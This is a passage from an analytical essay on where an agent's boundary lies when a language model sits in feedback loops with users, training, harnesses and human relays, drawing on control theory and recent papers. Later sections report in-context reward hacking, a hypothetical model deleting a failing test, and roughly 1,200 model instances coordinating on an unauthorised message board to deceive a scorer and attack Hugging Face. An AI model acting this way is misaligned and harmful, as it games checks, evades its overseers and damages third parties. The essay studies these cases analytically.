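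As with the test's message in arrangement B, an experimenter can replace each of the user's answers with a fixed reply, such as "Got it, thanks." If the model still explains the exception a second time, that explanation didn't depend on the user's answer. If it moves on, the wrong answer prompted the second explanation. The experimenter also has to show the user different explanations and check whether the replies change. If the user types "OK" to everything, the loop is open even when the model's responses depend on the user's replies.

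If both checks succeed, the disturbance test can show what the lesson controls. The experimenter might give the user a web page that says every fourth year is a leap year without exception. Without correction, the user would presumably keep getting century years wrong. If the lesson makes the user's answers correct again, but no longer does so when the model sees only the fixed reply, then the correctness of those answers is a controlled variable. The user set its reference value with the original request. But a user who looks up each answer will meet that value without learning anything.

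In many other conversations, the user exercises control. Someone who asks for a birthday poem may reply that the first draft is too long and the second too gloomy. The user corrects drafts that stray from what they want, and the model follows when the user changes the subject. Barandiaran and Almendros observe that people in chats continually steer the conversation and ignore wrong answers, so the person and the model together tolerate many mistakes. Without the person, mistakes can accumulate. If each step of a 50-step job independently has a 98% chance of success, the whole job has only about a 36% chance.

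Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, claims more generally that when a person and a language model communicate, only the person enforces correctness, only people are accountable, and what the output counts for depends on what people do with it. Fenoglio holds that this is true however capable the model becomes. The birthday poem fits this description well, but the leap-year lesson fits it less easily, because there the model identifies wrong answers. Fenoglio could reply that the rule about century years is a human rule and that the user can always overrule the model. But a system can correct errors without the authority to set the standard, as a thermostat does when it corrects the temperature to a setting someone else chose.

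If the loop criterion counts everything the loop needs as part of the agent, it oddly makes the user part of the agent that is teaching them, because the loop that controls the user's answers can't work without the user.

### From one model to the next

The slowest of these loops goes through training. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, reject the picture of a language model as a passive predictor and argue that its text already acts on the world. They describe four paths:

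- People publish the model's text on web pages.
- Users ask for plans and carry them out.
- Other software takes the text as input.
- People learn ideas from the model and come to think differently.

A fix for the date function could take any of them. For instance, a developer might post the fix on a forum, or get into the habit of counting leap days after reading it.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, language models in 2023 lacked a fast way for these effects to get back to them. Companies trained a new generation only about once a year, and the effects of the old one mostly didn't reach the new one's training. Kulveit and colleagues expected feedback to reach training in three ways. The developer of the next model might train it on web pages without removing the old model's text. A company might further train (fine-tune) later versions of the same model on users' conversations. Or it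 might update a model continuously, using its outputs and the users' responses as they arrive. Each loop would be tighter than the one before, in that it takes less time, successive versions share more of their parameters, and interactions make up a larger part of the training data.

These routes also return different information. A forum post may give a fix without showing whether it worked, while a conversation in which the user complains that the test still fails includes the outcome. Ortega and colleagues warned that a model retrained on a large amount of its own text would only confirm its biases. Suppose people wrongly call 1900 a leap year in 10% of what they write on the subject, and a badly trained model does so in 30%. If the model writes a fifth of the new text and the next model learns the overall error rate, that model's rate is 14%, and its successor's is 10.8%. If the model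 writes all of the new text, the rate stays at 30%. Even in the first case, the rate only falls towards the 10% in people's writing, because nothing in this loop checks the text against a calendar.

Kulveit and colleagues add that successive models must be similar enough, and capable enough, to "self-identify" with one another. Some such condition is necessary because a closed loop has to lead back to the system that acted. If one company's model writes the forum post and another company's model trains on it, neither model has received the effects of its own action. It is hard to say how similar the models must be, though. If somebody replaced a thermostat every night with another of the same make and setting, the loop would keep the house just as warm, whether or not anyone regarded the devices as one thermostat.

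An experimenter could test for this loop by training the next model twice, once with the old model's text and once without it. This would be extremely expensive for a large model. The test would also miss the fourth path, because text that people wrote in their own words after learning something from the old model would be in both training sets.

### Predictions that change what they predict

The mathematical treatment of such cases is performative prediction, which Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. An ordinary forecast leaves its subject alone, as a weather forecast leaves the rain. A performative one affects it, as when a traffic app predicts a clear road and thousands of drivers take it. If *θ* stands for the model and *D*(*θ*) for the data that appear once people are using it, its average error is

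PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*),

where ℓ is the error on one piece of data *z*. The model appears twice, because it both makes the predictions and affects the data they are about.

This creates two standards of success. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it brings about, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if its error on the data it brings about is no higher than any other model's error would be on the data that other model would bring about.

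To see how the two can differ, suppose a new device has two names, A and B, and writers tend to copy the one the model predicts. If the model gives A probability *θ*, writers use A with probability 0.1 + 0.8*θ*. The model's error for each use is the squared difference between *θ* and the outcome, which is 1 for A and 0 for B.

| Model's probability for name A | Share of writers who use A | Average squared error |
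| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 82% | 0.15 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.10 |

If the first model predicts 0.9, A appears in 82% of the new text, so the next model predicts 0.82. A then appears in 76%, and repeated retraining slowly approaches 0.5, the only stable value. That value also has the highest error in the table. The optimal predictions are 0 and 1, because they push nearly everyone towards the same name and make the writing easy to predict.

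Kulveit and colleagues expect that closing the loop would lead models to learn to change the world to match their predictions, without anyone intending it. In this example, each round of retraining instead changes the predictions to fit the existing text as well as possible. It does not reward a prediction for having made the text more predictable. A training process would have to compare the long-term results of different predictions to find the values 0 and 1.

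The example supports their view better if 90% of writers use whichever name the model gives the higher probability. Retraining then settles at 0.9 if the first model favoured A and at 0.1 if it favoured B. The early model's preference persists, although nobody trained for that either. *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* describes a similar case, in which a model finds a good way to explain a formula, users learn the explanation and put it in papers, and the next round of training reinforces the computation that produced it. The post explicitly denies that the model has to want anything for this to happen.

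Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the error function meets certain mathematical conditions. The proof doesn't establish that the stable point is good or true.

### Memory, web access and training since 2023

Since 2023, new methods have let the effects of a model's text reach the model sooner, mostly without retraining. A 2025 revision of *Transforming Agency* describes memory systems that write and organise summaries of earlier text and put them back into the context. If a user complains on Monday that a fix failed, the complaint can be back in the context on Friday. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a model without such a system to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. The summaries do not alter the model, and in 2026 Gunsilius and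 colleagues still described the parameters as fixed during use.

Web access has shortened another route from a model's output back to its input. If somebody publishes a model's answer, the model may now find it in a search within days, before the next round of training, though strictly speaking a model that can search is no longer a model without tools. Kulveit and colleagues already mentioned Bing Chat and Google Bard, which could search the web, as a minimal version of the loop. By 2025, Barandiaran and Almendros listed browsers and search engines among the many tools that developers connect to models. They also describe the rapid spread of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for such connections that Anthropic released in November 2024.

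Developers now deliberately train models on model-generated text. Kulveit and colleagues considered model text that remained on the web because nobody filtered it out. The Chinese company DeepSeek, by contrast, used a large model to generate about 800,000 examples of reasoning and trained smaller models on them, according to Barandiaran and Almendros. The text goes from one model to another without passing through the world. Whether it contains anything beyond the first model's opinions depends on how developers select the examples. Checking answers against known results adds outside information, unlike asking the same model for its opinion.

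Continuous updating, the tightest of the three routes, seems to have advanced the least. In 2026, Rafiee and Sutton discussed it as a research area called continual learning, and described language models as systems that learn by imitating patterns in human-generated data.

### A difference of kind or of degree

*Generating meaning*, by Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, gives the main argument that a language model differs in kind from a living agent. Brains and language models both build models that can generate what they expect to encounter. But an organism has to predict and control how its own movements change what it senses. It learns by acting, and each action also tests its model of the world. Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues believe that genuine understanding requires this interaction with the world, and that the passive training of generative AI doesn't provide it.

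Rafiee and Sutton support this view with the example of a system that has watched many traffic lights. It can predict that yellow follows green, but it cannot work out what to do when the light breaks, because it has learned what usually happens and not how to change it. The example applies less clearly to a language model, whose training text includes accounts of people repairing traffic lights. The analysis by Ortega and colleagues suggests that such accounts may not be enough, because they record what the repairer did but often omit what the repairer knew.

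The word "passive" also fits the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text that people wrote, better than it fits later stages. In those later stages, companies commonly use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer and a person or another program scores it. The scores are then used to adjust the model's parameters, which affects its later answers. This is a closed but narrow feedback loop, and it ends before most users see the model.

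Barandiaran and Almendros raise a different objection, which a faster loop would not remove. They apply the three conditions for agency that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set out in 2009. A language model fails the individuality condition because it doesn't produce or maintain itself, and its activity doesn't directly affect it. It fails the normativity condition because its goals come from outside and nothing is at stake for it. It partly fails the interactional asymmetry condition because it does nothing until a prompt arrives and then follows a fixed, though probabilistic, course to the next output.

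They qualify this last verdict because of the generation loop, in which a model changes the course it follows by writing text that it will later read. This makes it more of a source of its own activity, especially once developers add memory, planning and tools. So they accept that feedback moves a model towards agency on one of the three conditions, but deny that it is enough. They also acknowledge that their verdict depends on a theory of what a mind is. If a mind is a system that draws conclusions from representations of the world, as some philosophers hold, they think language models comfortably count as agents.

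In the same paper, Barandiaran and Almendros remark that it is hard to tell what the system would be. It could be the text as it passes through the network, the fixed set of operations that transforms the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes. They treat this difficulty as part of the case against individuality. The problem doesn't arise for a bacterium, because it makes its own membrane.

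Kulveit and colleagues argue that language models differ from living agents mostly in degree. All text has some effect on the world, some of those effects return to the model, and the loop tightens as more of them return and as they return faster. This fits the earlier finding that loops can be more or less closed. It doesn't answer the objection about self-maintenance, because a model could receive the results of its actions every second and still depend on a company to pay for its electricity.

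*Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* also points out that whether the loop is closed depends on what happens outside the AI, so it is not an intrinsic property of the AI. This makes the loop criterion hard to apply to retraining. If a company stops removing model-written text from its training data, the model already in use keeps the same parameters and gives the same answers, but its text now reaches its successor. By the loop criterion, the model has become part of a larger agent that includes the web pages, the people who write them and the company's training process.

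## A language model inside a harness

In arrangement B, the harness returns the effects of a fix to the model within minutes and without any retraining.

### One turn of the cycle

After the model's first fix for the date function, the test output shows that the function returned 3 instead of 2. The next turn of the cycle goes as follows.

| Step | In this repair | Part that does it | Role in the loop |
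| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build the context | Puts together the request, the tool descriptions, the first fix and the message about the 3 | Harness | Remembers, and selects what the model can sense |
| Call the model | Produces a tool call that removes the extra leap day | Model | Decides |
| Parse the tool call | Finds the tool's name and arguments and checks that the call is allowed | Harness | Can block the decision |
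| Execute it | Edits the file and runs the test | Terminal | Acts, then senses |
| Return the result | Adds the test's output to the record | Harness | Remembers |
| Stop or repeat | Finishes, because the test passes | Model or harness | Ends the run |

The roles don't match the parts one to one, because sensing involves three parts. The test produces a reading, the harness passes it on and the model takes it in. If the test prints 900 lines and the harness keeps only the last 100, the line about the 3 may never reach the model. The harness also determines what happens when it can't parse a tool call. It might return an error message, or call the model again with the same context and keep no record of the failed attempt.

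The harness keeps the record of what the model has tried. The file contains the current version of the function, but not the earlier fixes.

A run ends when the model writes an ordinary reply instead of a tool call, or when the harness stops it at a limit on time or steps. If the model's last reply wrongly states that the test passes and the harness doesn't check, the fault stays in place. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) includes protection against this in its definition of a harness, which has four conditions: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools for perceiving and changing an environment; active selection of what enters the context; and at least one control that doesn't depend on the model following instructions. A program that only copied text between the model and the terminal would close the loop but would not be a harness by this definition.

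Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, define an agent functionally as a goal-directed closed loop that perceives, keeps track of a task, decides, acts and adapts to feedback. They also define an agent based on a language model by its construction, as a model plus a harness. They exclude the goal and the environment from the agent's components, although the loop can't run without an environment. They therefore use the loop to describe what an agent does, but specify separately what it includes.

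### Which part does the controlling

Researchers who use control theory to describe these systems disagree about where the control is. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, call the harness the controller. They write *s*ₜ for everything the system has stored at step *t*, and *c*(*s*ₜ) for the context that the harness makes from it. The model's output *a*ₜ is a random draw that depends only on this context:

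*a*ₜ ~ *π*(· | *c*(*s*ₜ)).

The harness then combines the stored state, the model's output and the observed result into the next state, *s*ₜ₊₁. The model has no direct access to *s*ₜ and no memory except what the harness puts in the next context, and evidence of a mistake reaches it only if the harness passes it on. For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues describe the model as open-loop and attribute adaptation and error recovery to the harness.

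They make the harness responsible for stability, meaning that the run tends not to move away from its goal, for how fast relevant information drops out of the context, and for control lag, the number of steps between the harness detecting a fault and a correction reaching the model. A better model may cause fewer faults, but it can't shorten the lag.

The model can't close the loop through the test by itself, just as a thermostat's rule can't close its loop by itself. The harness can't either, because the loop stays open if the model's output doesn't depend on the message. In the thermostat, the controller is the part that turns what is sensed into what is done. In arrangement B, the model does most of this by turning "returned 3 instead of 2" into an edit that removes one day.

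Zhang and colleagues accept that the model and the harness together make up the agent that a company deploys. If the controller were the whole agent, this account would make the harness the agent and the model something the harness uses.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes control as divided between a "learned core", the model, and an "engineered runtime", which stores memory, enforces permissions, retries failed actions and stops the run. The two communicate only through text in a set format. The title alludes to Descartes's separation of mind and body, though the paper makes no metaphysical claim. An animal's brain has no comparable division, because the circuits that predict, remember and select actions are densely connected. In an artificial agent, any information the model needs about the state of the run has to reach it as text. This makes the system sensitive to small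 changes in wording or format, even when the meaning stays the same.

Training can move control from the harness into the model. Suppose the harness requires the model to reread the whole file after two failed fixes. If the developer trains the model by reinforcement learning on thousands of repairs, it may start to reread the file without being told, and the developer can then delete the rule. *The Cartesian Cut* predicts that more control will move into the model this way, which would make that control harder for people to inspect or restrict. The text interface remains, but the division between model and harness matters less. Guo and colleagues describe the same trend and add that it doesn't eliminate the harness.

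This is awkward for the loop criterion. Under that criterion, the agent and its boundary are the same before and after the training, because the same parts close the same loop. Yet the model now makes a decision that the harness used to make. On the Cartesian account, the cut between the model and the harness lies inside the agent, not at its edge. If a company sells the two as one product, users never see the cut.

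Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, define agency as authority to change parts of the control loop while it is running, such as the controller's parameters, the choice of controller, the connections between components, or the goal. They distinguish five levels of agency, each of which includes the powers of the levels below. In software repair, the levels might look like this.

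| Level | What the system can change | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing, because its rule is fixed | A script reruns the test every hour |
| 2 | Its memory or internal parameters | The next fix takes account of earlier failures |
| 3 | Which of the available tools or strategies it uses | The model looks up the documentation instead of editing again |
| 4 | The workflow | The model adds a step that writes a new test before each edit |
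| 5 | The goal | The model decides to repair every date function, not only the one that failed |

Eslami and Yu distinguish agency from autonomy, which is the ability to operate without outside intervention. A thermostat with a fixed rule can be fully autonomous, but it has no agency in their sense, even though it closes a loop. Control theory has standard ways to keep a system stable when its parameters change slowly or when it switches between controllers, but Eslami and Yu warn that a system that does both at once may need tighter limits than either would need alone.

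Their account has an advantage over the loop criterion, because the file and the test can be in the loop without having authority over it. But someone has to draw the system's boundary before the account can be applied, since a power counts towards a system's agency if the system itself exercises it. Suppose the harness switches to a different model after two failures. If the system is the model and the harness together, it has the authority to change controllers, but if it is the model alone, the change comes from outside.

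### The same model in different harnesses

Changing the harness while keeping the model fixed can produce very different scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports GPT-6 Astra's scores in two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover by making moves. The Standard harness carries forward the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that it still fits in the context.

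| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize's headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best scores in each harness, but they come from different effort settings. Astra scored about 36 points higher in the second harness than in the first at maximum effort, and about 45 points higher at high effort. Even with effort set to none, it scored 34 points higher in the second harness than at maximum effort in the first.

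OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offers an explanation, based on tests of the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra suggest the same explanation.

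Both harnesses return the game's response to each move, so both close the loop between sensing and acting. They differ mainly in memory. In the Standard harness, the model receives the results of its moves but can lose the reasoning behind them unless it has written the important parts in its notes.

*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) varied both the harness and the model. The task was to control a simulated robot arm to follow instructions such as placing a flower pot next to a bottle opener. Hickok chose 60 episodes, half easy and half hard, and first tried the language model GPT-6.1 Sol in three harnesses.

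- When the model moved the arm directly through tool calls, it succeeded in 35% of episodes.
- When it wrote programs to locate the objects and calculate the arm's movements, it succeeded in 67%.
- When it could also hand the grasping to Galaxea 0.5, a separate model trained to control the arm, it succeeded in 85%. Galaxea 0.5 alone succeeded in 53%.

Hickok then kept the last harness and changed the language model. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 85% of episodes, Gemini 4 Argon in 77%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 in 65% and MiMo v2.6 Pro in 55%.

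Hickok concludes that the harness matters more than the model. Scores vary by 50 points across harnesses and 30 across models. But the best harness contains a second trained model, so part of the gain comes from using two models. Without Galaxea, the harnesses differ by 32 points, barely more than the models do. In the harness where the language model writes programs and does its own grasping, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 67% and DeepSeek 30%, although Hickok stopped some of these comparisons before all 60 episodes were complete. The simulator also pauses while the language model computes, so the scores don't include the effects of delay.

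Zhang and colleagues ran a more balanced experiment, testing every combination of three models and three harnesses. Each combination made two attempts at each of 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software faults. The minimal harness had no retries or checks of its own. The improved harness condensed the context and retried failed tool calls. The full harness also checked each step, looked for repeated actions and could return to any of the last ten saved states.

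| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Zhang and colleagues found that scores varied more with the harness than with the model. The variance of a model's scores across the three harnesses averaged 18.48, which is 7.8 times the average variance across the three models within a single harness (2.37). A different model scored highest in each harness.

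The ratio of 7.8 depends on which models and harnesses the study compared. It used models that were close together on a public leaderboard and harnesses that differed by design. If it had included a much weaker model, the models would have accounted for more of the variance. The study limits its claim to models of similar ability and doesn't present 7.8 as a general figure. Some rankings also depend on very small differences in score. In the minimal harness, GLM-5.1 leads Kimi K2.6 by half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts.

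### Why a contribution is not enough

These experiments show that the harness contributes to success, but that doesn't make it part of the agent, any more than the nerve in Adams and Aizawa's example is part of the muscle.

A large share of the variance doesn't change this, because the share depends on what the experimenter varies. If Zhang and colleagues had compared easy problems with very hard ones, the problems might have affected the scores more than the harnesses did, yet nobody would count a problem as part of the agent that solves it. A part can also be essential without causing any variance. Each of the three harnesses has to write the model's edits to the files, and every score would be zero if none of them did. But if they all do it perfectly, this step explains none of the difference between their scores.

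A better argument for counting Astra's preserved reasoning as part of the agent is that it serves as a memory, like Otto's notebook. This argument doesn't depend on the rise in the score. If the stored reasoning were full of mistakes and made Astra play worse, it would still be a memory, just as a person's false memories are still memories.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness that let it write and run programs. During one maze game, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to deal with combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize describes results from this harness as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The fact that the model wrote these programs for its own use isn't enough to make them part of the agent, just as a jig that a carpenter makes to hold a piece of wood isn't part of the carpenter's body.

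The scores help people decide what to test, even if they disagree about where the agent ends. A company that wants to know how well a coding agent will repair its software has to test the model in the harness it plans to use. Someone who wants to compare two models needs to separate each model's contribution from the harness's. Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers either use the same harness for every model or vary both the model and the harness and report how much each contributed. They also ask researchers to describe the harness when they publish scores.

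### Faults that feedback creates

Testing a model without feedback can miss faults that appear only when the model receives the results of its work. Suppose a test wrongly expects 3 days from 28 February to 1 March 2024, and the model writes a correct function that returns 2. Without feedback, the function stays correct. If the model receives the failed test result, it may change the function until it returns the incorrect answer, 3.

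This is an example of in-context reward hacking. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the measure of success to get a higher score without doing the intended task. It is mostly a problem in training, where the score changes the model's parameters. In 2024, Pan et al. and McKee-Reid et al. drew attention to a form that occurs during use, as a model repeatedly revises its output in response to feedback. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, explains that this can happen while the parameters stay fixed, because the model adapts to the feedback in its context.

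*COBALT* (2026) tested coding models with incorrect test cases. The models could change their own programs but not the tests, so the right response was to keep a correct program despite repeated reports that it had failed. Even the latest models followed the incorrect feedback in many cases. Training on examples with faulty feedback reduced this behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

The loop in the date example still controls the test result, but a pass no longer means that the function is right. Anyone investigating has to look at the model, the harness and the test together, but whoever wrote the test needs to correct the 3.

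### Timers, retries and swapped models

Suppose the company adds a timer that restarts the model every hour with a blank context and an instruction to repair any failing test. If the model makes an incorrect fix at ten o'clock, that fix is still in the file at eleven, when the test fails again and the model receives the failure message. The loop therefore continues from one run to the next, with the file as its memory.

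The loop needs the timer to restart the model, so under a loose reading of the loop criterion, the timer is part of the agent. But the timer sends the same signal whether or not the last fix worked. A narrower criterion could include only the parts that carry the effects of earlier outputs. That would exclude the timer and the electricity supply but keep the file and the test. It would also include a program that restarts the model only when the test fails, because that program's signal depends on the last fix and so carries some of the feedback.

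The timer also makes the model look more active. One of Barandiaran and Almendros's points against language models was that they do nothing until a prompt arrives. With a timer, prompts arrive all day without anyone typing them. But a company can add a timer in a few minutes without changing how the model works, so the timer seems a poor reason to regard the model as a different kind of thing.

A harness can also close a loop without the model. Suppose the test fails because a database doesn't respond. The harness waits a second and runs the test again, then waits two seconds and tries once more, and the test passes. The harness acted, sensed the result and adjusted its next action without calling the model. If one of the model's fixes breaks ten other tests, a harness that can restore saved files might undo the fix automatically, in which case the fix is the disturbance that the loop corrects.

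Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey similar arrangements in physical systems. A conventional controller keeps the system stable from moment to moment, while a language model occasionally changes a setting, such as the reference value. If a call to the model fails, the last setting remains in effect. For example, a model might choose a building's target temperature every ten minutes, and a thermostat would maintain the last target even if the connection to the model broke. Du and Chan place the model above the controller, as a slow supervisor, whereas Zhang and colleagues place it below, governed by the controller. Both descriptions can be right because they refer to different loops.

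By the loop criterion, the thermostat is one agent, and the thermostat and the model together are a larger agent that contains it. The harness that retries a test is likewise an agent inside a larger one. Choosing a time span helps separate the two loops, since the retries take seconds and the repair takes minutes. But a fast model may write a new fix in less time than the harness spends waiting for a database, and then speed no longer separates them.

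A harness may also swap models in the middle of a job. Suppose one company's model writes two unsuccessful fixes, and the harness then sends the whole record to another company's model, which writes a third fix that works. The first model's output changed the test result, and that result shaped the second model's output, so the loop continued through the swap. Under the loop criterion, there is therefore one agent throughout. There are two agents under the limit of control and the density of interaction, because both criteria draw the boundary around the model.

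De Macedo's definition fits the first answer, because a harness doesn't need any particular model and can switch models to control the run. This seems reasonable for deciding who has been working on the company's repair, but it is less useful for explaining why the third fix succeeded. The second model may handle calendars better, or the record of two failures may have helped it. An experimenter could test this by giving the first model a third attempt with the same record.

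### About 1,200 instances and one message board

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a large cybersecurity test on many copies of its models, some of GPT-5.6 Sol and others of an unreleased model. OpenAI meant to keep the copies isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

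The instances exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Many had impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to deceive the program that scored the test. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find out how the scorer worked.

Each instance had its own task and sequence of actions and results, so there were at least as many loops as instances. The board connected the loops. When one instance found a method that worked against Hugging Face, another confirmed it and posted the result, and hundreds then turned to the same target. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 instances, Wijk and colleagues found nine that had received work traceable to that coordinator.

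Some effects came back to the group but not to the instance that had caused them. Certain instances arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had submitted their work and stopped running. The others could use this information to decide what to do next, so the group's loop was closed even though the loop of the instance that had obtained it was open. Other instances ran experiments that risked ruining their own tasks because the results might help the group. These experiments are good evidence of a larger loop, since they are hard to explain by looking only at each instance's own task.

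It is less clear whether the group controlled anything as a whole. If one thermostat heats a room to 70°F and another cools it to 65°F, they affect each other through the air, which forms a closed path through both. But they work against each other and have no shared target. The instances on the board shared an aim and developed signals such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid interfering with one another, but they still duplicated work and sometimes conflicted.

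One way to apply Powers's disturbance test is to remove some of the instances and see whether the others make up for the loss. Something like this happened by the morning of 12 July, when many runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell considerably. The group may have been unable to replace its coordinators, or the remaining instances may have had less reason to continue because the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer. A sealed simulation could separate these explanations by stopping the coordinators in some groups while the work was still going well. It could also replace the posts in other groups with irrelevant ones to measure how much each instance's behaviour depended on the board.

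Each instance had a loop for its own task, and at least one larger loop ran through the message board. The larger loop had no fixed membership, because instances joined and left throughout, and an instance that had read the board but not yet posted or acted on it had not yet influenced the others. If the loop criterion covers everything the larger loop needed, the agent includes hundreds of instances of two different models, their harnesses and the shared storage that held the messages. If it covers only what each smaller loop needed, there were about 1,200 agents, and the message board was part of their environment.

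## People who carry out a model's output

In arrangement C, a person does what the harness does in arrangement B, copying each fix into the file and pasting the test's output back into the conversation. The loop passes the same tests for closure. Only the person carries text in either direction, so the loop depends on the person as much as on the model. If the loop criterion makes the harness part of the agent in B, it should make the person part of the agent in C.

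### Whose agent is it?

We can understand this result by treating the person as something the model acts through. Kulveit and colleagues count users who carry out a model's plans as one of its means of acting, and they call each token it writes to a user a "micro-action". They argue that a language model interacts physically with the world even though it has no tangible body. In arrangement C, the person edits the file and reads the test result for the model.

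The model's second fix removes the extra leap day because the message about the 3 is in its context, and it makes no difference whether a trainee or a senior engineer pasted that message. If three colleagues took turns pasting whatever came next, the fixes would be the same apart from random variation in the model's sampling.

In *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, the philosopher Jörg Noller (2025) takes the opposite view, that the model is part of an extended human agency. Noller holds that the model has no intentions of its own, and that people pursue their purposes through it while it also changes which actions they think possible or worthwhile. He compares it with older aids to thought, such as writing, but points out that a notebook doesn't adapt its contents to what its owner has just said.

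The repair is happening because the person noticed the failing test. They also chose this model and will decide when to stop. If they lose patience after the second fix and paste the whole conversation into another company's model, the same job goes on. Replacing the person, by contrast, would leave the fixes unchanged.

Both views have trouble with conflicts of interest. Unlike a robot arm, the person in arrangement C has their own plans and may leave. Noller discusses an objection to the other view from the philosopher Haraldsen, that many digital systems serve the commercial interests of the companies behind them, sometimes against those of their users. If a model recommends its maker's paid date service when a free library would do, it is odd to call that recommendation an extension of the user's agency. Noller accepts that such conflicts occur and wants an account of extended agency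 to include them.

The loop fits both views equally well, because its arrows are the same whether the person or the model comes first, just as Biehl's formulas were the same for an agent and its environment. If we take the criterion literally, the person and the model are both parts of one agent, and the criterion doesn't determine which of them is in charge.

### Relay, adviser and controller

A relay passes on what it receives, a controller decides what to do, and an adviser proposes an action for somebody else to accept or reject. Three questions help determine which of these roles the person and the model have.

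- **Would the person do something else if the output were bad?** Suppose the model makes the failing test pass by deleting it. A relay deletes the test. An experimenter could find out by slipping a bad fix into the conversation, much as Powers disturbed a cursor to see whether anyone was holding it still.
- **Who sets the reference value?** The person may want the test to pass, or may be working towards a target that a manager or the model has given them.
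- **Who chooses what goes back to the model?** The person may paste everything, or only the lines they think matter.

Three versions of arrangement C show how the answers change the roles.

| | Trainee | Reviewer | Specialist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What happens to a bad fix | The trainee applies it | The reviewer rejects it and asks for another | The specialist spots it, having already decided what the code should do |
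| Who sets the reference value | A manager, who wants the test to pass | The reviewer, who also wants correct dates in other years | The specialist |
| What goes back to the model | All the output it requests | The lines the reviewer thinks relevant, with comments | Only the next instruction |
| Role of the person | Relay | Controller | Controller |
| Role of the model | Controller | Adviser | Tool |

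The specialist has worked out that the function counts the leap day twice and asks the model only for the line that subtracts one. If the test still fails, the specialist decides what to try next and asks for a different line. The loop still passes through the model, just as the thermostat's loop passes through the furnace, but the specialist makes the decisions. The loop criterion therefore gives the same result in all three columns. The person and the model are both parts of the agent, even though the model directs the repair in one case and only writes the line it is asked for in another.

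Real cases often don't fit a single column. A programmer in a hurry may set the target, like someone who sets a thermostat and goes to bed, and then act as a relay by pasting in every fix unread. A worker may instead receive a target from an AI agent but refuse any step that looks illegal.

Calling a fix "bad" also requires a standard. Deleting the test achieves the goal of having no failing tests, but not the goal of producing correct dates. A reviewer who judges a fix only by whether the test passes adds nothing to what the test already checks. Reviewers are useful because they can apply standards that the model's instructions leave out.

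### The person who placed AlphaGo's stones

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) reports that Aja Huang of DeepMind transferred the moves "to and from the real board" on which Lee played, so AlphaGo's moves and its information about Lee's replies both passed through Huang.

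The person who placed AlphaGo's stones in its match against Lee was almost purely a relay. AlphaGo's developers had set its goal, which was to win, and the rules of Go left no choice about what to report, because the program needed every move exactly as Lee played it. In the fourth game, which Lee won, AlphaGo fell behind and played some strange moves that lost it points, and the person placed those on the board too.

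Huang was capable of judging a move. According to Leiden University (2016), he had entered his own Go program, AjaGo, in a computer games competition ten years earlier, and he then helped develop AlphaGo. "Relay" describes what someone does in a particular loop, not how much they know. If Huang had replaced a move with one of his own, it would no longer have been AlphaGo's move, which would have defeated the purpose of the match.

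According to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was so unusual that Michael Redmond, a professional player commentating on the match, took it for an error in transmission. From the board alone, he could not tell whether AlphaGo had chosen the move or Huang had relayed it wrongly. If Huang had misplaced the stone without noticing, AlphaGo would have gone on calculating from a position that no longer matched the board.

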